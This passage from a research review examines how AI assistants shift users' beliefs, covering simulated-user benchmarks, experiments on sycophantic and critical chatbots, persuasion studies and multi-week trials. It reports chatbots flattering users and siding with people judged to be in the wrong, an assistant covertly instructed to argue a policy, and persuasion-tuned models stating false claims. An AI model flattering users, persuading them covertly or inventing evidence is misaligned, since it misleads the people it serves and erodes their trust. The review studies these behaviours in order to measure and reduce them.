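The condition where the assistant knew the score is better evidence, because the simulated users had the same kind of history and only the assistant's prompt changed. The trend reversed with all three models. In one example, a user believed that a site's moderators were secretly discussing him. Without the score, the assistant called this alarming and asked whether he had noticed other signs that they were watching him. With the score in its prompt, it said it couldn't confirm what the moderators intended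 and offered to explain how moderation usually works.

So the replies affected what the simulated users wrote next. It is less clear whether they affected anything like belief, since a conversation that turns to moderation rules will score lower even if the user's suspicions haven't changed. Shimgekar and colleagues warn that a lower score is not evidence of weaker delusions. They tested how closely each simulated user's writing resembled the real person's, but not whether the real person would have reacted the same way.

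### Hidden goals in ImpactBench

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ran 48,540 much shorter conversations, of at most six turns, with ten assistants. Each simulated user has an ordinary goal and a hidden one. One learner, for example, wants help choosing between a design course and a programming course, but secretly aims to get the assistant to choose for her. The simulator follows instructions to make certain moves at set turns, such as mentioning the enrolment deadline at turn three, and improvises the rest. In a trial, repeated conversations differed on 6.1% of their scheduled objectives with these fixed moves, compared with 18.9% without them.

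To choose the simulator, the researchers had six models play users in ten scenarios. Five experts rated the results for realism without knowing which model had written each one, and Claude Sonnet 5 came first. Experts later rated 86 conversations from the finished system. They found the user somewhat or very realistic in 81% of them, and said the user put significant or extreme pressure on the assistant in 71%. These ratings show that the conversations look plausible, but comparing them with what real people write would be a stronger test.

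ImpactBench does not record the user's beliefs. A judge model reads each conversation and decides whether the assistant behaved in a particular way. Overall, assistants showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the undesirable one in 53.1%. They did worse on several behaviours that could affect beliefs:

- On a set of tests about giving people information while leaving the judgement to them, assistants showed the desirable behaviours 47% of the time and avoided the undesirable ones 26% of the time.
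- They avoided excessive flattery and praise in only 37% of the conversations that tested for it.
- They did better with prompts suggesting psychosis, where they avoided the undesirable behaviours 72% of the time, though this figure rests on just three behaviours.

Assistants also differed widely. GPT-5.6 Terra avoided undesirable behaviours related to users' psychology in 59% of conversations, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 24%. In one conversation about a job offer, Terra began with a balanced comparison, but when the frustrated user demanded a definite answer, it told them to turn the offer down. After the user questioned this, it admitted that it had sounded too certain. A judge that read only the last reply would have missed this lapse.

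Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that these failure rates don't estimate how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, and that six turns can't represent belief change. The comparison between assistants also has a weakness. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user against every assistant, including itself, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged every assistant, including itself. Luna finished second overall, behind Terra, a model from the same company. These rankings may be deserved, but a second judge from another company would help to rule out favouritism.

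### Whether simulated users talk like people

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran the same experiment with people and with simulated users. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to and rank four versions of an assistant. Then GPT-4o played each participant, using that person's demographic details and written description of their values. A model scored both the participants' and GPT-4o's messages from 1 to 10.

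| Trait of the user's messages | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with and praising the assistant | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the assistant as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Reciting details from the user's profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Natural, informal writing | 7.28 | 2.27 |

People almost never flattered the assistant, and 90% of them got the lowest possible score for flattery. The simulated users also differed much less from one another than people did, especially when they talked about their emotional wellbeing. The simulated users favoured safe subjects such as remote work and universal basic income, while people also brought up abortion, immigration and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. A study of polarisation that let GPT-4o choose the subject would therefore leave out some of the most polarised ones.

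The assistant's next reply also tended to be more sycophantic after a real user became more agreeable, but slightly less sycophantic after a simulated user did. The feedback that drives a spiral in Chandra and colleagues' model therefore appeared in the human conversations, but in the simulated ones half of it, the user's effect on the assistant, was reversed.

Even so, the simulated users as a group ranked the four assistants in the same order as people did. They were much worse at predicting individuals' preferences. A simulated user picked its participant's favourite assistant 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. By comparison, people's own ratings and rankings, given minutes apart, agreed on the favourite 69% of the time.

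GPT-4o is an old model, but newer research has also found simulators too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on practical tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in much the same style and showed little realistic frustration, so assistants succeeded more often with them than with people.

In disputes over opinions, however, some recent models playing the user contradict the assistant more than people do. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a view the user had stated. Several models then wrote the user's next message, and a judge model recorded whether that message disputed what the assistant had said or insisted on the user's position.

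| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The two Claude models in the table each wrote messages for only about 200 of the conversations, so their figures are less precise. Luna pushed back equally often whether the assistant agreed or disagreed with the user. Its reaction depended more on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a view, Luna pushed back 16% of the time if a judge model considered the view correct and 58% of the time if not. Real users pushed back 7% and 12% of the time, respectively.

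In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, because the fall takes forever when seen from outside. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees an object cross the event horizon. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulator Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong. A simulator like this would make an assistant that endorses falsehoods look less harmful than it is, because the simulated user corrects them.

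Showing Luna examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs, but did not make its pushback depend more on whether the assistant agreed. Telling it to use only knowledge that the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, restored a realistic difference between how often it pushed back on challenges and on endorsements. It still disputed most of the challenges that the judge considered mistaken. A simulator can therefore push back about as often as people do but at the wrong moments, so researchers need to check both how often and when it pushes back.

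### Whether they change their minds like people

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can simulate how people change their minds, which is a different skill from sounding like a person. They asked 391 people in the UK to rate their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each subject. Six models then each simulated every participant, given that person's real starting view and the same comments.

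The models changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Comparing only the average change can hide this difference. If 20 people in 100 move two points and the rest don't move, the average change is 0.4 points. If 50 simulated users in 100 move one point and the rest don't move, the average is similar, at 0.5 points.

Five of the six models showed no significant bias in either direction, but their predictions for individuals missed by 0.64 to 0.82 points on average, a large error on a five-point scale. Most models also gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. There was practically no relationship between the comments that participants found convincing and the ones that the models playing them found convincing.

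When the models had to infer a participant's starting view from demographics, personality and familiarity with the subject, all six got the distribution of starting views wrong, and their final views were then wrong too. Once a model had the real starting view, adding demographics and personality made no consistent difference. A simulated tenant therefore needs a real tenant's starting view, though a detailed life story may make it more convincing to read.

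Wording also affected the models more than it affected people. Half the participants saw each statement in reversed form. Gemini 3 Flash's simulated users lowered their support for a basic income by 0.54 points with one wording and 0.05 with the other, while people lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36. Tests should therefore use both wordings and average the results.

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) found that models conform more than people do. Twelve models played the roles of 341 participants from an earlier study, who had rated political statements, seen other people's ratings and then had a chance to change their own. Eleven of the models followed the others' ratings more closely than the participants had. If simulated users defer to an assistant in the same way, they will exaggerate how much it changes or reinforces users' beliefs.

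In both studies, each simulated user revised a given belief only once. Over twenty turns, errors can accumulate because each revision starts from the result of the last. Pohl and colleagues call this *simulation drift* and argue that it takes simulated users further and further from the realistic starting views they depend on. They did not measure it, but an example shows how serious it could be. Suppose a simulator moves a user's view 10% of the remaining distance to the middle of the scale every turn, whatever the assistant writes. A tenant who starts at 6 on a seven-point scale, two points above the middle, will be at about 4.2 after twenty turns (4 + 2 × 0.9²⁰). The assistant would appear to have made her far more moderate even though it had no effect.

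Repeating the test with a neutral assistant would reveal this drift, because the simulated tenant would still end up with the same view. But subtracting the neutral result removes the drift only if the drift is equally strong with both assistants.

### How an agreeable user creates a false finding

An agreeable simulator can produce belief reinforcement that no real user would experience. For example, a simulated tenant writes that rent control works, and the assistant agrees. Because the simulator is also built on a model trained to please, it thanks the assistant and repeats the point more firmly. When the researchers ask how certain the tenant is, the simulator bases its answer on a transcript in which both sides agree, and gives a higher number than before. After twenty turns, the number is close to 100. A real tenant might have lost interest at turn five or remembered a friend who disagrees.

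A second test can pair the same simulator with an assistant that argues *against* rent control. If the tenant's certainty falls as easily as it rose, the simulator may simply be going along with whoever it talks to. Real people can be persuaded too, so this is a warning sign rather than proof. The evidence is stronger if real people who read the same arguments change their views much less.

The persona can have the same effect. Spiral-Bench, a twenty-turn test of whether assistants encourage delusional spirals, uses a simulated user described as "open-minded, curious, and suggestible". This is a sensible way to find out which assistants will encourage a spiral once someone has started one, but it can't show how many users would start one, because the researchers decided in advance how easily the simulated user is led.

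Running more simulated users doesn't solve the problem if they are nearly alike. Statisticians estimate how much independent information a group provides with the formula

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

where n is the size of the group and r is the correlation between any two members' responses. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand simulated users provide about as much information as ten independent people. An analysis that treats them as a thousand separate people will report far too small a margin of error.

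### Training a model to play the user

Most simulated users are assistant models instructed to act like a user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (*Flipping the Dialogue*, 2025) instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the human side of about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations. It learned to predict the user's next message from the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted. It also learned to produce a signal that ends the conversation.

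| Test | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages (people score 94%) | 74% | 95% |
| Ending conversations where the real user did (0–100) | 1 | 64 |
| Staying in the user's role | 39% | 94% |
| Keeping to the original request when the assistant suggests something else | 71% | 95% |

In the role test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o usually dropped the user role and tried to answer. The smaller GPT-4o mini stayed in role twice as often, so being a better assistant did not make a model a better simulated user. The choice of simulator also affected how well the assistant performed. As the assistant, GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of maths and coding problems when another GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

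A model trained this way should be less prone to the agreeable loop, because it varies more, gives up when a real person might and is harder to divert. But keeping to a request for a Python function is different from keeping to a belief about rent control. Naous and colleagues didn't measure beliefs, and their training data contain only what users typed, so they don't show whether someone who stopped replying was convinced, annoyed or busy. To learn how people change their minds, a simulator would need conversations during which researchers also asked users about their beliefs.

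### Deciding which conclusions to keep

Simulations are better at comparing assistants than at measuring how much people's beliefs change. Suppose a simulated tenant's certainty starts at 60 and rises to 85 with assistant A, 75 with assistant B and 70 with a neutral assistant. Compared with the neutral assistant, A added 15 points and B added 5. If the simulated tenant reacts twice as strongly as a real person would, the real effects are 7.5 and 2.5 points, but A still reinforces the belief more than B does.

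The ranking of assistants can be wrong if the simulator's errors affect one assistant more than the other. A simulator like Luna disputes false statements, so if B gets more facts wrong, the simulated tenant will resist B more than a real tenant would, and B will look safer than it is. PRISM-X is encouraging because its simulators reproduced people's overall ranking despite behaving differently from people. But it ranked assistants by how much users liked them, which may be easier to reproduce than how much the assistants changed users' minds. And when the simulators ranked the real participants' transcripts instead of holding their own conversations, they swapped the top two assistants.

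A researcher can decide what to keep in five steps:

1. *Subtract the neutral assistant's result.* If little remains, the simulator produced most of the change.
2. *Change the simulator.* Repeat the test with a model from another company and, if possible, one trained on human messages. Keep the order of two assistants only if it stays the same.
3. *Check the simulator's reactions against real conversations*, as Huang did, to see whether it pushes back when people do. If it reacts mainly to errors of fact, compare the assistants on questions where they are equally accurate.
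4. *Report the result as a comparison.* "A reinforces simulated tenants' views more than B does" is a conclusion that the test can support. "A makes tenants 15 points more certain" is not, and neither is "one tenant in ten would become convinced".
5. *Measure people to find the size.* Give the assistants that differed most to real users, starting with the subjects and turns where the simulated users' beliefs diverged.

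## Running experiments with people over one conversation

Researchers measure how much an assistant changes real people's beliefs by asking people for their views, randomly assigning them to different conversations, and asking again. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups' later answers that is too big to be luck must come from the conversations.

What that difference means depends on what the researchers compare. Suppose they ask supporters of rent control how certain they are, from 0 to 100, and every group starts with an average of 70. These made-up averages come from afterwards:

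| Group | Average certainty afterwards |
|---|---|
| Assistant told to agree | 76 |
| Assistant told to challenge | 66 |
| Ordinary assistant with no such instructions | 71 |
| No conversation | 72 |

The agreeable assistant's users end up 10 points more certain than the challenging assistant's, so an assistant's style affects certainty. They end up only 4 points more certain than people who talked to nobody. That group becomes 2 points more certain just from answering the same question twice. The ordinary assistant's users become 1 point more certain, which leaves them 1 point less certain than the group with no conversation. All of these comparisons are correct, but only the last one measures how an ordinary conversation with a chatbot affects a tenant's certainty.

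Some researchers have the control group talk to a chatbot about an unrelated topic, such as travel, instead of having no conversation. This also controls for any effect of spending ten minutes with a chatbot. Much of the conflict between published findings comes from such design choices.

### Agreeable assistants against critical ones

The most prominent result on personal advice comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 models side with people who ask for advice. The models sided with the person telling the story 51% of the time when Reddit users had judged that person to be in the wrong.

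They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read one reply, which either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table compares people who got sycophantic replies with those who got critical ones.

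| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | +2.04 points (62%) | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 points (43%) | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 points (25%) | −10% |

By these figures, the critical chatbot's users scored about 4.2 in the live chat and the sycophantic chatbot's users about 5.2. Nobody knows how people would have answered without a conversation. Many people who recall an old quarrel probably think they were mostly right. If they would have answered 5.2 anyway, the sycophantic chatbot had no effect and the critical one made people doubt themselves. If they would have answered 4.2, the sycophantic chatbot caused the whole difference.

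Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group. When they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval, so an assistant may reinforce a user's view just by not objecting to it. The sycophantic chatbot in the live chat endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, which makes that condition realistic.

Two other results don't depend on the missing group. Participants trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A warm tone made no significant difference to their judgements, so making an assistant sound colder probably wouldn't protect users.

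Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, added an ordinary assistant to the comparison. They had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth, the ordinary assistant, had no special instructions. Participants changed their rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. They became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and in 3.6% of those with the ordinary one.

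The ordinary version was already quite sycophantic. In separate tests, it agreed with the user's stated view 72–80% of the time, compared with 50% for a neutral model. Telling it to be sycophantic may therefore not change its behavior much. With only about 50 people per version, the study could also easily have missed a moderate effect.

Participants' confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. That increase is hard to interpret without a comparison group that had no conversation. The chatbots may have made people more confident, or people may become surer of any view they have just spent a few minutes defending.

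### Adding a conversation about something else

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, with a neutral conversation for comparison. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty, and then had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Each person got one of four versions:

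- a chatbot with no special instructions
- a chatbot told to validate the participant's view
- a chatbot told to question it and suggest other perspectives
- a chatbot that talked about owning cats and dogs

The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and changed the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, no longer included a chatbot without instructions. It found that extremity came mainly from the selective supply of facts and that validation made people enjoy the conversation.

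According to Iyer, the sycophantic chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points, while the disagreeable one lowered it by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The sycophantic chatbot also raised certainty by 4.04 points, and the disagreeable one lowered it. Nearly half of the 5-point difference in extremity between the two chatbots therefore came from the disagreeable one making people more moderate.

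They had expected the chatbot with no instructions to make people more extreme as well, but it had no significant effect. This is the result that comes closest to ordinary use, and it got far less attention than the others. It is also less precise than it sounds. The margin of error for a difference between two groups depends on how many people are in each group (*n*) and how much people's changes vary (the standard deviation, *s*):

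margin of error ≈ 2 × s × √(2/n)

The first experiment had about 270 people per group. If changes in extremity had a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error would be about 2.6 points either way, so even an estimate of zero would be compatible with a true effect almost as large as the sycophantic chatbot's. The experiment therefore gives no sign that an ordinary chatbot makes people more extreme, but it can't rule out a small effect.

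Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tested ordinary assistants on a much wider range of policies to see whether chatbots change people's views the way a good public discussion does. Their standard was the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts, and then answers the same survey again. They took 65 proposals from four such polls in the US. About half concerned taxes, benefits, voting and energy, and the rest how chatbots should behave.

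They recruited 4,088 Americans and gave each of them one of 12 policy topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. On average, the policy conversations lasted ten minutes and people sent 6.6 messages.

About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots. These averages include movement in either direction, so they also include people who just answered a little differently the second time. The average view on each proposal tended to move the same way as it had in the deliberative poll, which is stronger evidence that the conversations had an effect. There was no sign of this pattern among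 people who had talked about travel.

But the conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. In the deliberative polls, the gap between the parties had shrunk by 0.31 points. After the chatbot conversations, the gap was 0.03 points wider than before, which is indistinguishable from no change. Hewitt and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and the figure compares answers before and after without subtracting the change in the travel group.

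They did make that comparison for the overall spread of views. The standard deviation rose by 0.11 points on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. The increase was statistically significant in a simple before-and-after comparison, so a researcher without a control group might have reported that chatbots polarise people. Compared with the travel group, it was not quite significant (p = 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time).

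In their blog post about the study, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt suggest that sycophancy may explain why the chatbots did not reduce polarisation as the deliberative polls had. That is possible, but the polls differ from a chat in many other ways. For example, a landlord who spends a weekend in a room with tenants may come to like them, and the chatbot experiment offered no such contact.

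### Against no conversation at all

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by Conlon and Schwardmann, is the most direct test of whether a sycophantic assistant makes people's decisions diverge. It covers 30 decisions that economists and psychologists often study. In one, participants divided money between a savings account and an investment fund. In others, they forecast a company's earnings, decided how much to give to a stranger, or rated a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Most of the decisions affected how much participants earned.

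Each of about 1,500 Americans made ten of the decisions. For each one, the participant first said which way they were leaning, for example toward giving the stranger a lot or a little. They then made the decision either straight away, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to a more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot's instructions imitated the style of products like ChatGPT. The sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident about their leaning. Both ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

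Conversations lasted about three minutes. They began with a suggested message that described the decision and stated the participant's leaning, which made it easy for the chatbot to be sycophantic.

Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments that could come up and had a language model check which ones the chatbot raised. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise arguments that suited the participant's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised were on the participant's side. In all 30 tasks, it was also more agreeable than disagreeable and more flattering than critical.

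Yet choices converged. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between people who leaned one way and people who leaned the other, in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chat. The chatbot's effect on that gap is

change in the gap = change among those leaning up − change among those leaning down

Those who leaned toward a higher number chose 0.113 standard deviations lower after talking to the ordinary chatbot, and those who leaned toward a lower number chose 0.103 higher. The conversations narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.216, about a fifth of the 1.03 gap without a chat.

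The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the decrease was at least marginally significant in just ten. Only one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed marginal evidence that the gap grew. Convergence did not differ significantly between moral and other decisions, or between decisions with a correct answer and those without.

Some of the convergence in the three yes-or-no tasks may be an artefact of randomness. If nearly everyone who leans toward yes chooses yes, any extra randomness can only bring the groups closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty about their choices instead of the choices themselves, average convergence fell to 0.13 but remained significant. Randomness also can't explain the whole result because the chatbot made answers more accurate in the tasks that had a correct answer.

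Participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision. In the rent control example, the tenant and her landlord likewise moved closer together while each became more certain.

The more sycophantic chatbot shows most clearly why a no-chat comparison group matters. It was 59 points more likely to raise an argument that suited the participant, and 77% of its arguments were on the participant's side. People who used it ended up about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than people who used the ordinary chatbot, but 0.03 closer together than people who had no chat, which is not a significant difference. The extra sycophancy therefore cancelled the convergence that the ordinary chatbot produced, without causing divergence. Comparing only the two chatbots would have suggested that sycophancy drives people apart.

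#### Whether the market offers something worse

To check whether the experiment's chatbots were comparable to the products people use, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading products of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 73% were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than its more sycophantic one.

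This comparison covers only the model's first reply to a user it knows nothing about. A chatbot with months of stored memories might behave differently.

Companies could also make future models more sycophantic if users wanted that. After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they would want to use it again. They found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance.

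These results seem to contradict Cheng and colleagues and Rathje and colleagues, who found that people prefer sycophantic chatbots. But those two studies compared sycophancy with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with a chatbot's ordinary level of sycophancy. Naveed and Fain found both patterns in one study. Their participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. People apparently dislike an assistant that corrects them but don't want more flattery than they already get.

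People asked for the chatbot's help more often in complex tasks and in tasks with a correct answer, and less often in moral tasks, where it might do most harm. Choices converged at least as much in the tasks where people wanted help as in the others.

#### What experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. When asked to assume that it was, 82% predicted that it would push choices further apart, and only 10% predicted convergence as large as the actual result. Senior researchers did no better than junior ones.

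The survey had just drawn respondents' attention to sycophancy, which probably made their forecasts more pessimistic. Still, their mistake is understandable. Suppose a user has thought of only her own side's arguments, and a chatbot gives her three arguments for that side and two against. The two against are what change her decision, but the chatbot seems to be feeding her bias because most of its arguments support her side.

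Conlon and Schwardmann favour an explanation of this kind, in which people learn something from the chatbot and also discount its flattery. Choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts, but not when the conversation lasted longer. This evidence is only correlational, because they did not control how many facts the chatbot stated. They found no sign that flattery made people more receptive to criticism, or that opposing arguments influenced people more than supporting ones.

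### What chatbots can do when told to persuade

Chatbots have much larger effects when researchers tell them to persuade people, which the ordinary assistants in these experiments were not told to do. Interest in persuasive chatbots grew after Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

The largest test so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 people in the UK talked to one of 19 models, which was instructed to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. On a scale from 0 to 100, support for the chatbot's position was 9.4 points higher in a typical condition than in a control group that nobody had tried to persuade. Among people who initially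 disagreed with the position, it was 15.2 points higher. The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would raise these figures to 15.9 and 26.5.

The most persuasive single strategy was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than one point, whichever method the researchers used, so a chatbot doesn't need to know much about someone to change their mind.

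However, when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. More likely, accuracy fell because a model that has to keep producing evidence starts to run out of good evidence.

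Testing whether chatbots are more persuasive than people requires a different comparison group, one that receives messages from people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that made this comparison and found practically no average difference. This means the models were about as persuasive as people, not that they failed to persuade anyone.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in live conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who helped choose the issues, did paid research beforehand and earned bonuses for success. The debaters raised support for their position by 8.3 points relative to people who chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who began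 opposed to a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This may help explain why the pooled studies found no difference, if many of them compared messages of similar length.

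A chatbot that argues for one position can also make people's views more alike. In the 2025 experiments, people who disagreed with the chatbot's position moved further toward it than the average participant did, so the two sides ended up closer together. But the average view also moved toward that position, which the researchers had chosen. Researchers who reported only the gap between the two sides would miss that shift.

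### Why the experiments disagree

Three of the experiments on ordinary or agreeable assistants included people who did not discuss the topic. The results of these three experiments conflict less than their headlines suggest.

| Experiment | Comparison group | Ordinary assistant | Assistant told to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Chat about pets | No significant rise in extremity | More extreme |
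| Hewitt and colleagues | Chat about travel | No significant change in spread | Not tested |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | Choices closer together | No significant change |

None of the three studies found clear evidence that ordinary assistants drive people's views apart. Their results differ mainly for assistants told to agree with users, which made attitudes more extreme in one experiment but left the gap between choices unchanged in another.

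The instructions may have differed in strength. Even Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot devoted nearly a quarter of its arguments to the other side. If one-sided facts make people more extreme, a chatbot that gives only supporting facts should have a bigger effect. Researchers could check this by scoring the conversations from both experiments on the same measures.

The topics also differed. Most people have heard the arguments about gun control and may see their position as part of their identity. Few have a settled view on how much stock a shop should order when demand is uncertain, so they can learn something even from slanted advice. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identity. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Hewitt and colleagues' ordinary assistants did not widen the gap between the parties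 even on taxes and fossil fuels.

Users may be most vulnerable when they ask about personal conflicts. An assistant discussing rent control can bring in studies that the tenant has never read, but when she describes a quarrel with her sister, it has only what she has told it, so it has few facts with which to challenge her account. Cheng and colleagues found that their sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

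Whether an experiment measured attitudes or choices may also matter. Participants lose nothing by moving a slider from 80 to 85, but they can lose money by putting too much into a risky fund. People with money at stake may focus more on what the chatbot said than on how pleasant it was. But Conlon and Schwardmann's results were similar for financial and non-financial decisions, which is some evidence against this explanation.

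Finally, participants may guess what the researchers want and go along with it, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. Someone who is asked about gun control again after a chatbot has spent five minutes praising their views on it can probably work out what the study is about. Comparing them with people who talked about pets doesn't solve this problem, because the pets group has no reason to think that anyone expects their views on guns to change. Demand effects could therefore exaggerate the influence of both the sycophantic and the disagreeable chatbot.

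Researchers can worry less about participants simply giving the expected answer when that answer costs the participants money. In a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give real money to Save the Children, and the AI was more than three times as effective. So people who seem persuaded by a chatbot are not always just being polite to researchers. Nobody has shown that the small rise in extremity caused by sycophantic chatbots is also more than politeness.

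A single experiment could test most of these explanations. It would give each participant one familiar dispute and one unfamiliar decision, and assign an ordinary assistant, an agreeable one or no conversation to each. Afterwards, participants would rate their view and their certainty, and make a choice that costs them money. For rent control, they might divide ten dollars of their payment between a tenants' charity and a landlords' association. If the agreeable assistant raised a tenant's rating of rent control but left her donation unchanged, demand effects would be a likely reason. If it changed both measures for rent control but neither for the unfamiliar decision, the topic would matter more than the kind of measure.

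## Following people over days and weeks

Experiments with a single conversation usually measure people's views within minutes of it. Over months of use, the effect of one conversation may fade before the next or add to the next one's effect, and some subjects may hardly ever come up. A *longitudinal study*, which measures the same people repeatedly over days, weeks or months, can show which of these things happen.

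Suppose each conversation about rent control makes a tenant 2 points more certain on a 100-point scale. If nothing fades, eight weekly conversations make her 16 points more certain. If half of any gain fades each week, she never gains more than 4 points, however long she continues. If she also raises the subject only once every four weeks, she never gains more than about 2.1. A single-conversation experiment leaves out both how quickly the gain fades and how often people return to the subject.

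### Choices in the design

Three randomised trials from 2026 approached this differently. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) secretly told an assistant to argue about one economic policy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a three-week trial in which people discussed personal dilemmas. In *Tailored to you*, a five-day study from Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) varied what information the assistant had about its users.

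| Length | Twelve weeks | Three weeks | Five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,160 | 1,364 | 992 |
| Subject | Anything the user liked | Personal dilemmas from a list | A set question about relationships |
| Amount of use | Paid for at least ten conversations a week | Twelve conversations | One conversation a day |
| What the assistant knew beforehand | A profile from the user's usual assistant, if they had one | Nothing | Nothing, earlier conversations or a survey profile |
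| Main comparison | Covert argument or none | Sycophantic or neutral replies | Personalised or unpersonalised replies |

The length of a study limits what it can detect. A five-day study can show whether people come to like an assistant, but not whether an opinion that changed in the first week has changed back by the eighth. Longer studies cost more and lose more participants.

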